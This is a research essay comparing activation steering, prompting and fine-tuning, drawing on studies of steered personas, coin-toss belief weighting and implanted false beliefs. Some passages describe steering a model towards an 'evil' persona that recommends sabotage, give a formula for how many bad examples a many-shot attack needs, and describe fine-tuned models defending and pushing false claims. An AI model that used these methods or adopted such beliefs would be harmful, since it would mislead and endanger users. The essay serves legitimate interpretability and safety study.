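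For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Let *A* = (1, 0) and *d* = (0, 1). With the context, *W* multiplies *A* + *d* and gives (1, 1). To get the same result without the context, we add Δ*W* to *W*. Δ*W* is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), divided by 1, so its rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0). *W* + Δ*W* then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by *A* alone also gives (1, 1).

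Suppose a second question has *A* = (0, 1) and the context again adds (0, 1). The correct result is (0, 2), but the updated matrix gives (0, 1), the same as the original matrix without context. Dherin and colleagues prove that the update has no effect on any input at right angles to the *A* it was computed from.

A different update, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), would work for both questions. But for a third question with *A* = (1, 1), it would add (0, 2), while the context adds only (0, 1). So a fixed matrix can match the context's effect on several questions and still be wrong for another.

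### The extra vector and the extension to Llama and Gemma

Changing *W* corrects only the MLP's input. The attention output also stays in the residual stream, and the MLP adds its output to it. In the example, the block with the context ends with (1, 1) plus the MLP's output. The updated block without the context ends with (1, 0) plus the same output, so it falls short by (0, 1), which is *d*.

Dherin and colleagues make up the difference by adding *d* to the block's final bias, a vector that the block adds to its output for every input. Activation steering adds a vector in the same way, so in this description a prompt acts like a small weight edit combined with a steering vector. The weight edit resembles the edits researchers use to change a single fact stored in a model, and Dherin and colleagues regard such edits and steering vectors as two aspects of one phenomenon.

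The likeness to ordinary steering is only approximate, because *d* varies from token to token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transmuting prompts into weights* that the fixed vector closest to all the token-specific ones, measured by squared error, is their average. This gives a theoretical reason for building steering vectors from average differences, which researchers had been doing mainly because it worked. But the closest fixed vector may not be very close, as Heyman and Vandeputte's results with constant vectors at a single layer showed.

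Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to every token position and to a more realistic block design, and checked it on small regression models. Llama and Gemma blocks have no final bias to absorb *d*. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, instead absorb it by changing the last weight matrix in a Llama-style block and a vector that rescales the output in a Gemma-style block. Their proof also covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

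They tried this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they calculated new weights, then ran the model with those weights but without the prompt or the words it had already written. At standard numerical precision, it chose the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. At a lower precision, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable form of the calculation raised this to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model when the context included an image.

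Goldwaser and colleagues stress that the update "must be recomputed at each step". Their procedure runs the model with the prompt, records the activations, and then calculates the weights that would reproduce them, so the model still has to process the prompt.

They also say that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer actually runs this learning procedure. Dherin and colleagues write the updates as a series of gradient descent steps, one for each token of context, but note that any series of additions to the weights can be written this way with a suitable choice of error measure. Their better evidence of learning comes from a small regression model, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real fine-tuning on the same examples. That result concerns a simple task, and Shen and colleagues' objections about real language models still apply.

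### Whether the equivalence shows that prompts bypass reasons

Suppose a prompt tells a model that a borrower repaid his last two loans, and the model recommends lending to him again. Someone could get the same recommendation without the prompt by making the right changes to the model's weights. If changing the weights bypasses the model's reasons, it may seem that the prompt must bypass them too.

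But the equivalence holds for any context. A sound argument, a page of filler and a string of random characters each produce some *d*, and the formula converts any *d* into a weight change. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds even for an untrained network. Such a network has no reasoning to engage or bypass. The equivalence therefore can't show that prompts bypass reasons, because it would show this for good evidence as well as for random characters. Nor can it show that weight changes engage reasons, because random characters would then count as an argument.

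It also doesn't show that the two influences work by the same means, which the argument for treating prompts and steering alike requires. Different means can have the same result, as they did with the honest cousin and the drug. In the model, *d* depends on which words attention picks out and how it combines them, but the formula takes *d* as given. Dherin and colleagues describe the weight update as part of a different computation, which the hardware never performs.

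However, the equivalence weakens the proposed distinction that a prompt changes a model's input, while steering and fine-tuning change the model itself. The same output can come from the original weights with the context or from altered weights without it, so at any single token we can describe the context's effect as a change in either the input or the model.

Whether a prompt changes the model depends on what counts as the model. If the model is its stored weights, neither a prompt nor a steering vector changes it, but fine-tuning does. If the model is its present way of answering a question, prompts and steering vectors both change it. To distinguish prompts from steering vectors, it is better to define the model as the rule that takes the whole text, prompt included, and gives probabilities for the next token. A prompt doesn't change this rule because it is part of the input, whereas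 a steering vector changes the rule for as long as the vector is applied.

This definition separates prompts from steering, but the distinction depends on what we count as input. A company can make its assistant cheerful either with a system prompt that customers never see or by fine-tuning. To the customer, the hidden prompt is as much a part of the product as the weights are. It is hard to see why the choice between them should matter morally just because the prompt is text.

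*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), a paper on steering, shows that small weight changes and shifts in activations have approximately the same effects. Its interventions on activations came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% of the parameters trained. The two aren't fully interchangeable, because the approximation may fail for large changes, and combining weight updates with activation interventions worked better than using either alone.

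In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting. They define adaptation by its results rather than its mechanism, as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They still distinguish the three mechanisms, using a metaphor in which fine-tuning reshapes a landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path across it.

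The comparison uses eight criteria, including reliability, side effects, cost and ease of reversal. These help an engineer choose a method, but none of them concerns whether the method gives the model anything to consider. An honest explanation and a well-made steering vector could both do well on them. Putting prompting and steering in the same category therefore tells us little about whether they engage reasons.

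### What persistence adds

Real fine-tuning outlasts the conversation. A prompt's effect can't be made to last by calculating the equivalent weight change once and saving it, because each token has its own equivalent change.

Mazzawi and colleagues looked for the single, fixed set of weight changes that could best replace an instruction. They ran Gemma 3 1B on completed examples of a task, with and without the instruction, and fitted the weight changes to the differences between the two runs. They then removed the instruction and tested the altered model.

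| Task | Original model with the instruction | Altered model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

The altered model also made toxic sentences harmless about as well as the prompted one, though its versions were less close in meaning to the reference answers. Recall of the invented entries fell sharply when the questions had a different format from those used to fit the changes. A permanent change averages the prompt's effect over many situations, so it is not simply the same change kept for longer, and what it loses depends on the task.

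How long an influence lasts doesn't determine whether it engages someone's reasons. The honest cousin's news might change the woman's opinion of her brother for years, while the drug might wear off by evening. Duration also doesn't reliably distinguish prompts from weight changes, since a company can put the same system prompt before every conversation for a year, or fine-tune a copy of a model and delete the copy after one question.

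Fine-tuning is more consequential because it persists. The change, along with any unwanted side effects, also affects conversations with people who had no part in making it. Ostermann and colleagues rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse and both prompting and steering as easy to reverse, although a developer who has kept the original weights can reload them.

Deleting the prompt's text can also limit how the model handles corrections. While the prompt about the two loans is in the context, later tokens can attend to it, so if a user adds that the repayment records were forged, the model can process the correction alongside the original claim. Once someone has converted the prompt into lasting weights and deleted it, the model may still favour the borrower, but the claim about repayment is no longer in its context. If the user then reports the forgery, the model may have no way to connect the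 report with its tendency to recommend the loan.

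## The view that steering changes priors while prompts supply evidence

Bigelow and colleagues propose that a prompt and a steering vector can lead a model to the same answer because both change the model's belief in a concept. In their account, examples in a prompt act as evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is how probable the concept was before any evidence. If they are right, we can measure the effects of prompts and steering vectors on one scale without concluding that they work by the same means.

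### Adding up log-odds

The account rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when written with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The woman deciding about her brother's loan might start out thinking he is as likely to be reliable as not, which means odds of 1. If reliable borrowers are four times as likely as unreliable ones to have repaid two loans, the honest cousin's report raises her odds to 4, a probability of 0.8.

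Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds something to the log-odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and positive values favour the claim. For a language model, the claim is that some concept, such as a persona, governs the answers. Bigelow and colleagues write its log-odds as

log-odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α)

- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt.
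- *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, so it is the model's ordinary prior.
- γ sets how much evidence the examples supply.
- α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. (It has nothing to do with the α that stood for steering strength in earlier formulas.)
- *m* is the steering strength, and a negative *m* steers away from the concept.
- *a* is how far one unit of steering moves the log-odds.

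The evidence term comes from the design of the prompts. Every example shows an answer that fits the concept, so each one makes the alternative less likely by the same factor, and the log-odds should rise in proportion to *N*. Earlier experiments had found that later examples have less and less effect, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply *N* by *N*^(−α), which gives *N*^(1 − α). An ideal reasoner would not discount independent examples, so this part of the formula describes how models behave and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

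The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction *d* among its activations. If so, the dot product of an activation *h* with *d* measures how strongly the concept is present, and the log-odds are *h* · *d* plus a constant. Adding *md* to the activation gives

(*h* + *md*) · *d* = *h* · *d* + *m*(*d* · *d*)

The log-odds rise by *m* times the squared length of *d*, whatever *h* was. Because the increase doesn't depend on what the model has read, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior.

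The formula also says how many examples it takes before the concept becomes more likely than not. At that crossover point the log-odds are 0, so γ*N*^(1 − α) = −(*am* + *b*), and solving for *N* gives

*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

If *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2 and *N*\* = (4 − *m*)². Without steering, the model starts at log-odds of −4, a probability of about 2%, and needs 16 examples to reach 50%. Steering with *m* = 2 reduces this to 4 examples, while *m* = −2 increases it to 36.

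### Fitting the formula to personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas that models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered in character. At the same time, they steered the model at a single layer with a difference-of-means vector for the persona. They tried 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination, and fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to the averages.

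They then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. Predictions and results had an average correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, where 1 would be perfect. A check on a Llama model with 70 billion weights also gave 0.98. Predicted and actual crossover points had correlations of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula fitted less closely for traits that models already favour (0.87).

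Near a crossover point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's behaviour abruptly. Some attackers fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies them, and the formula estimates how many examples that takes.

Bigelow and colleagues state most of the account's limits. The account covers only concepts with two options, though they also got a good fit on one task with three labels, and only one way of making vectors. It fits averages better than individual answers. Under very strong steering, the formula fails and the model's answers drift to 50%, even after a long prompt. Steering had no clear effect on one small model.

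The close fit shows only that, over a moderate range, the effects of steering and of examples add on the log-odds scale. This doesn't establish that steering changes a prior, because any theory on which the effects add would fit equally well, including one on which the vector just pushes the model towards the appropriate yes or no answers.

The linear assumption may not carry over to richer beliefs either. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model read long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve until its predictions had about the same average and spread. As they varied the average, the activations followed a curve rather than a straight line. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 brought the predicted average to 500 on the way, but made the predictions far too spread out. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.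 Steering in a straight line can therefore change the uncertainty of a model's predictions as well as their average.

### Why evidence is a ground and a shifted prior is not

The account unifies prompting and steering, since both add to a single sum, but it also suggests how they might differ. Suppose the honest cousin's report and the other cousin's drug each leave the woman with odds of 4 to 1 that her brother is reliable. A reliable man is more likely to repay loans, so the report gives her a reason for her confidence. The drug only raises the odds she starts from. If she later learns that the cousin made the report up, she should divide by 4 and return to even odds, but nothing she could learn about the loans would give her a reason to undo the drug's effect.

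A model's ordinary prior can be well grounded, since it comes from training and may reflect a great deal of evidence. The steering term has no such grounding, because whoever applies the vector chooses *m* and can choose it regardless of what is true.

"Evidence" is also a broad term here. A prompt with 128 callous answers is good evidence that the next answer in the text will be callous, but it is no reason to be callous. On this account, a prompt that gets a model to adopt a persona and a report about a borrower both count as evidence, though only the report gives a reason for the conclusion.

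The most serious difficulty is that we can't tell from the model's current answer whether the prior or the evidence produced it. In the worked example, steering at *m* = 2 with no examples gives log-odds of −2, and so do four examples without steering. An ideal reasoner choosing between two fixed possibilities needs only the total, and would respond to new evidence in the same way however that total arose. To find out whether a belief is based on evidence, we need a task in which the amount of evidence affects what the model does next.

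### Content and weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use coin tosses for this. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and at the start every chance is equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, an ideal observer gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads, and so does an observer who has seen 20 heads in 40. After one more head, the first observer moves to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of the belief. They call the number of new observations the belief is worth the weight of the belief. The two observers' beliefs have the same content, but their weights are 2 and 40.

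To measure the weight of a belief in a language model, researchers set up the belief, add the same new coin tosses to the prompt each time, and see how much the model's answer depends on the old proportion of heads and how much on the new one. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the final probability of heads is (all heads + 1)/82. That probability changes by 64/82 of any change in the old proportion and by 16/82 of any change in the new one. The old evidence therefore counts four times as much as the 16 new tosses, which gives it a weight of 64 tosses.

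Li and colleagues did this with nine open models of 8 to 397 billion weights. They set up the belief with a written record of tosses, a summary of the counts, a source's report of the coin's probability, or an instruction to assume one. In the models they could run themselves, they also used steering vectors. They measured the belief both from the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome and from its answer to a direct question about the coin.

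### What sixteen tosses do to a steered belief

Li and colleagues made a difference-of-means vector from coin-toss records with 75% heads and records with 25%. They added it once, in either direction, at the last few positions of a sixteen-toss record. Three models gave usable results. In the two with 8 billion weights, the vector shifted the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference in the record would have, and sometimes more. The researchers then appended either sixteen new tosses or an equally long passage about a town library. The table shows how much of the original shift remained. After sixteen new tosses, an ideal observer would keep 0.53 of the shift produced by a real sixteen-toss record.

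| Model | Real record, after 16 tosses | Steering vector, after 16 tosses | Steering vector, after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | at most 0.12 | 1.56 to 1.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | at most 0.24 | 1.00 to 1.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.29 | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

In both 8B models, the steered belief survived the library passage, so distance alone didn't weaken it. The new tosses weakened it much more than they weakened a belief based on real tosses. The models responded to the new tosses as strongly as usual, so the difference came from how weakly they held the steered belief, not from a general increase in their sensitivity to evidence.

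The result was different in Qwen3.8-27B, which kept 0.40 of the steered shift with the vector at sixteen positions, compared with 0.29 for a real record. Steering also changed its answer to the direct question, which it had barely done in the smaller models. Before running the larger models, Li and colleagues had predicted in writing that new evidence would erase one-shot steering. The prediction was wrong in the only larger model where they could test it. Three out of every four layers in Qwen3.8-27B replace attention to earlier tokens with a running summary, which may carry the vector's effect forward. But they had only one such model to steer, so something else about it could equally be the cause.

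Persistent steering, which is closer to what Bigelow and colleagues did, gave a different result. Li and colleagues describe the persistent vector as a log-odds offset that evidence doesn't remove. In Qwen3-8B, the vector also reduced the effect of sixteen new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10.

A prior over two hypotheses adds a constant offset to the log-odds, but a prior over a coin's bias has less effect as tosses accumulate. Suppose the model has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. A prior worth 20 tosses, 15 of them heads, would move its prediction from 0.5 to about 0.505. A constant offset of 1 on the log-odds would move it to 0.73, and would do the same after a million tosses. In the 8B models, evidence overrides one-shot steering too easily, and the effect of persistent steering never fades, so neither behaves like a prior about the coin.

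Li and colleagues also tried to increase the weight of a short record directly by steering. They took the average difference in activations between records of 64 tosses and records of 8, and added it to the activations for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steered short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one.

Work on storing memories as steering vectors shows a similar gap. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, recorded how a user's statement changed a model's activations, averaged the change, and added it back in a later conversation on the same subject. Broad preferences carried over to some extent, but facts did not. Vegetarianism, for instance, influenced later food suggestions, though only within a narrow range of steering strengths. When the prompt contained a fact such as "My dog's name is Pepper", two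 Qwen models used it properly in 96% to 98% of replies. With the stored vector instead, they did so in at most 15%, and at higher strengths they often just repeated the word "Pepper". The vector never helped them answer yes-or-no questions that depended on the fact. Jumle too attributes this to attention, which recomputes a prompt's effect for every question. Adding the same vector each time can shift the model's general preferences, but it doesn't give the model a fact it can reason from.

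### Models misjudge written evidence too

The distinction between changing priors and supplying evidence is harder to defend because models don't always give the evidence in text the right weight. A written record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence, and an ideal observer would give each a weight of 64. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues found that the record had a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. The weight also depended on whether they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads, although the two questions have the same answer.

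| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Layout also affected Llama-3.1-8B's prediction. When sixteen new tosses began on a new line, the prediction moved further towards them than an ideal observer's would, but it did not move when the same tosses continued the line of the old record.

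Some prompts had an effect much like persistent steering. When Li and colleagues told eight models to assume a certain probability of heads and asked about the next 100 tosses, none revised its answer in response to new tosses. Ignoring the new tosses is reasonable if the instruction says to disregard observations, as the strongest version did. But the result means that a prompt can also fix an answer without giving evidence for it and prevent later evidence from changing it.

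Li and colleagues propose that these models re-estimate the evidence behind a belief each time they answer, using whatever text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count. In one test, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all the text after the record. Llama-3.1-8B then kept only 0.34 of the belief's content and 0.29 of its weight, even though it had processed the 16 visible tosses with the hidden ones in view. The proposal would also explain why one-shot steering fades in the 8B models, since steering gives them no tosses to re-estimate from.

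When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked out the answer from the totals. All three then gave both a record and a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67. Without written reasoning, the same models had given the record a weight of 17 to 30 and the summary 16 to 107. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted the heads, its answer nearly always followed the miscount, so it was using what it had written.

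Some commercial models do well without being told to reason. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the record 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave both 66.

So a prompt can contain evidence that a model fails to weigh properly, which makes the claim that prompts add evidence while steering shifts priors too simple. Text still has an advantage, because a model that at first misjudges a record of tosses can go back and count them. Li and colleagues didn't try written reasoning on steered beliefs, but a steered model that counted the tosses would find that the record doesn't support the steered answer.

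### How firmly models hold implanted facts

We might call a belief shallow if new evidence easily removes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied depth in this sense by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims about the world, from minor news items to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the weights that store particular facts, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. They didn't test activation steering.

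By their definition, a deep belief affects the model's reasoning about related matters, holds up when challenged, and looks like real knowledge in the model's activations. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Prompted and fine-tuned models both applied claims like this to tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, but the edited models mostly failed to do so.

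When the researchers told the prompted models to doubt what they had been taught, or had a second model argue with them for four turns, the prompted models often returned to the truth. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their false beliefs, and some tried to persuade the second model. Only the most blatant falsehoods, such as the one about gravity, were easy to dislodge. In a separate test, giving a fine-tuned Qwen model more time to reason barely changed its false beliefs.

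Depth is therefore a poor guide to whether an influence engages a model's reasons. A fine-tuned model that defends a false claim against good arguments holds the belief more deeply than a prompted model that drops it, but is less open to reasons; the prompted model does what a reasonable person would do. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing. This didn't change how far the model came to believe the claim, although a careful reader would have considered who was making it. At least one model did better with prompts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B gave less weight to a source with a poor record and moved away from the source's figure once the tosses contradicted it.

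### How to test whether a steered belief answers to evidence

A belief responds properly to evidence if it changes by the right amount and for the right reasons. Existing experiments measure the amount but are less informative about the reasons, because new coin tosses can override a steered answer even if the model never treated that answer as a belief about the coin.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained models to track a changing state by applying a series of moves and writing down the state after each one. Then they altered the activation at one written state and left the text unchanged. If the model was working from the altered state, its next answer would be the result of applying the next move to that state. This happened 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2%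 for similar edits in unrelated directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. So altering an activation without changing the text can supply something that the model then uses in its computation.

Ordinary steering vectors did not pass a weaker test. Shih and colleagues used vectors that made one model put verbs into the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. To work well, these had to be 77 and 26 times as large as the change in activations that a suitable prompt causes. At the natural size they had little effect. They changed the answer without recreating the state that the model is normally in when it does the task. (Whether any text could produce the states they did create is a separate question.)

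A decisive experiment could combine this check with the coin tosses:

1. Set up pairs of beliefs that give the same answers to every question about the coin. One comes from a lopsided record, and the other from a balanced record of the same length plus a steering vector.
2. Add new tosses to both, in different numbers and in both directions, and compare how far each belief moves. Use a neutral passage and random vectors as controls.
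3. In other runs, add a retraction instead, such as a statement that the recorded tosses came from a different coin.
4. Ask for something that has to be worked out from the belief, such as the chance of three heads in a row.

If the steered belief responds to evidence, it should move as far as its partner when new tosses arrive. Moving much further would count against this as much as not moving. The model should also use the steered belief correctly in the further calculation. The retraction is the most informative step because it removes the grounds for a belief without offering evidence for the opposite. The belief based on the lopsided record should return to about 0.5. If the steered belief stays where it was, it never depended on the record. If it also returns to 0.5, the vector probably changed how the model read the record, which would make it hard to say that steering merely shifted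 a prior.

On current evidence, one-shot steering would fail the second step in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and might pass it in Qwen3.8-27B, so the experiment needs several models of each design at similar sizes. Li and colleagues suggest a related comparison for fine-tuning. They would train one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on the target probability until both make the same prediction, then test whether the two models revise it at the same rate.

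Even if a steered belief passed every step, it would be open to evidence only after steering had produced it. The woman who drank the tea might stop trusting her brother if she heard that he had defaulted on a loan, but the drug would still have caused her to trust him in the first place.

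## The view that steering creates states no prompt can produce

The drug in the woman's tea may leave her brain in a state that no news about her brother could have caused, and this could be what distinguishes the drug from the honest cousin's report. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue for a similar difference between steering and prompting in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They conclude that steering almost surely puts a language model in a state that isn't prompt-reachable, meaning that no text could produce it without intervention.

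In safety testing, researchers sometimes steer a model into misbehaving and take this as a sign that a clever prompt could do the same. Mishra and colleagues reject that inference. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a person's muscles by outside stimulation instead of through her own motor control.

### Prompts as separate points in a continuous space

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token prompts and 10 billion two-token prompts. The number of prompts within a model's length limit is enormous but finite. Without the limit, the prompts would still be countable, meaning they could all go in one numbered list. Each prompt produces one activation at its last token in a given layer, so the activations that prompts can produce there are countable too.

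The activations that prompts can produce lie in a continuous space. Suppose an activation had only one entry, and prompts could produce only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have zero probability of equalling any of the three, and adding a billion more reachable values wouldn't change that. Mishra and colleagues call the unreachable regions holes. A function is surjective if every point in its target is the output for some input, which means it has no holes.

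The existence of states that no prompt can produce doesn't prove that steering produces them. Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, and adding such a vector might move the model from one state that a prompt can produce to another.

### Why different prompts give different activations

To deal with this possibility, Mishra and colleagues adapt a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Nikolaou and colleagues show that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. (A function that never gives two inputs the same output is injective.) Their argument has four steps:

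1. Take two prompts, and let *D* be the squared distance between their last-token activations. *D* depends on the model's weights, and the prompts collide if *D* = 0.
2. The operations in a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so *D* is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as *x*² − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1.
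3. *D* isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights keeps the prompts apart. For example, one attention head could copy the first token at which they differ.
4. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it almost never squashes one into such a set.

"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

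Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. Their algorithm, SipIt, turns activations back into text. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

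### Random, averaged and specially chosen vectors

Mishra and colleagues replace *D* with the squared distance between a steered activation on one prompt and an unsteered activation on another. They show, for each of three kinds of vector, that this distance is nonzero for at least one choice of weights.

Steering with a random vector almost surely leads to a hole, a state that no prompt can produce. The same holds for a difference-of-means vector, because it is computed from averages of activations and is therefore also a real-analytic function of the weights. This proof requires at least two texts in each set, so it doesn't cover vectors made from a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate". It also assumes that the texts in a set never all have the same token at the same position. Mishra and colleagues say that sets used in practice meet this condition, but chat models usually put the same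 opening and closing tokens around every prompt, which seems to violate it. A different choice of example weights might repair the proof.

Someone could also choose a vector to be exactly the difference between two prompts' activations at one position. Steering then produces a match there by design, but the third theorem says that the match almost surely fails at the next token. Suppose one prompt gives the values 1 and then 4, and another gives 3 and then 5. Adding 2 turns the 1 into 3, but it turns the 4 into 6 instead of 5. (This ignores the effect of the first change on the second value.)

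The theorems concern a vector that stays the same at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte calculated a Δ that differs at each token and, at its layer, exactly reproduces the activations that an instruction causes. Some edits to activations therefore produce states that a prompt can also produce.

### Turning steered activations back into text

Mishra and colleagues tested this on three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used ten questions and a persona vector for "evil", which they added at a middle layer. When asked for advice on getting ahead quickly in a career, the Llama model recommended clear goals and a strong network without steering, but with steering it recommended sabotaging anyone who got in the way.

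SipIt recovered the original questions from the unsteered activations, but with the steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and question, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one. Mishra and colleagues then had it pick the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually recovered the original question word for word, even under strong steering. When they asked the model the recovered career question, it gave its usual advice.

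SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, and nobody could search all the longer ones. So the experiment illustrates the theorems but adds little support for them.

The nearest-token result is more informative about reasons, because it shows that the steered activations still identify the question. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the exact prompt if each activation has moved by less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens. So a model can be in a state no prompt can produce and still have every consideration in its prompt available, although it may not give those considerations their usual weight.

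### The objection to the Bayesian account

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior and examples in a prompt as evidence. Mishra and colleagues accept this as a useful abstraction, but they use their result to argue that the two can't be the same mechanism, because there may be no series of examples that reproduces the steered activations.

Proponents of this view are right about the mechanism, but the Bayesian account doesn't require matching activations. The records "heads, heads, tails" and "tails, heads, heads" provide the same evidence about a coin's bias, yet by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem they almost surely produce different activations. Different activations therefore don't rule out a shared description in terms of evidence. A more serious problem for the account is Li and colleagues' finding that steered beliefs respond to new coin tosses differently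 from beliefs based on a record.

### Why an exact mismatch has no moral weight

Putting a model in a state no prompt can produce is probably not enough to bypass its reasons. If it were, a steering vector a billionth of the usual length would bypass them, even though it would almost never change a word of any answer.

Steering with any nonzero vector creates a combination of activations that no prompt produces, regardless of the vector's size or how it was chosen. We can see this without the theorems. Adding a vector at layer 15 doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, and by injectivity those activations identify the prompt. So only the original prompt could match the steered run at every layer, but it produces the unsteered activation at layer 15.

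Batching can also cause a mismatch. Models often process several inputs in a batch, and its composition can slightly alter the results. Mishra and colleagues had to allow for this in their experiment, where they counted a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer than the next best. If a match had to be exact, an unsteered model could leave the reachable set because of the other inputs in its batch.

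Rounding has the opposite effect, since it can make different activations equal. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions between sampled prompts in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't cover rounding, though when they compressed a Llama model to 4 bits, its steered activations still didn't match any prompt. It would be strange if storing activations less precisely were enough to make an influence engage a model's reasons.

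A state also isn't suspicious just because other prompts can't reproduce it. "He repaid both loans" and "He has repaid both loans" almost surely never produce the same activation, yet they give the same reason for lending. A cup of coffee probably puts the woman in a brain state that no sentence could produce, but if she drinks one while the honest cousin is talking, she can still weigh the report.

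### When an unusual state changes the computation

A more plausible view is that steering bypasses reasons when it takes a model so far from its natural states that it no longer computes in its usual way. Natural states are those the model enters when it processes text without intervention. Researchers often picture them as lying on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, and call states far from it off-manifold. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches between prompted and steered states to future work, so their theorems don't settle whether this view is right.

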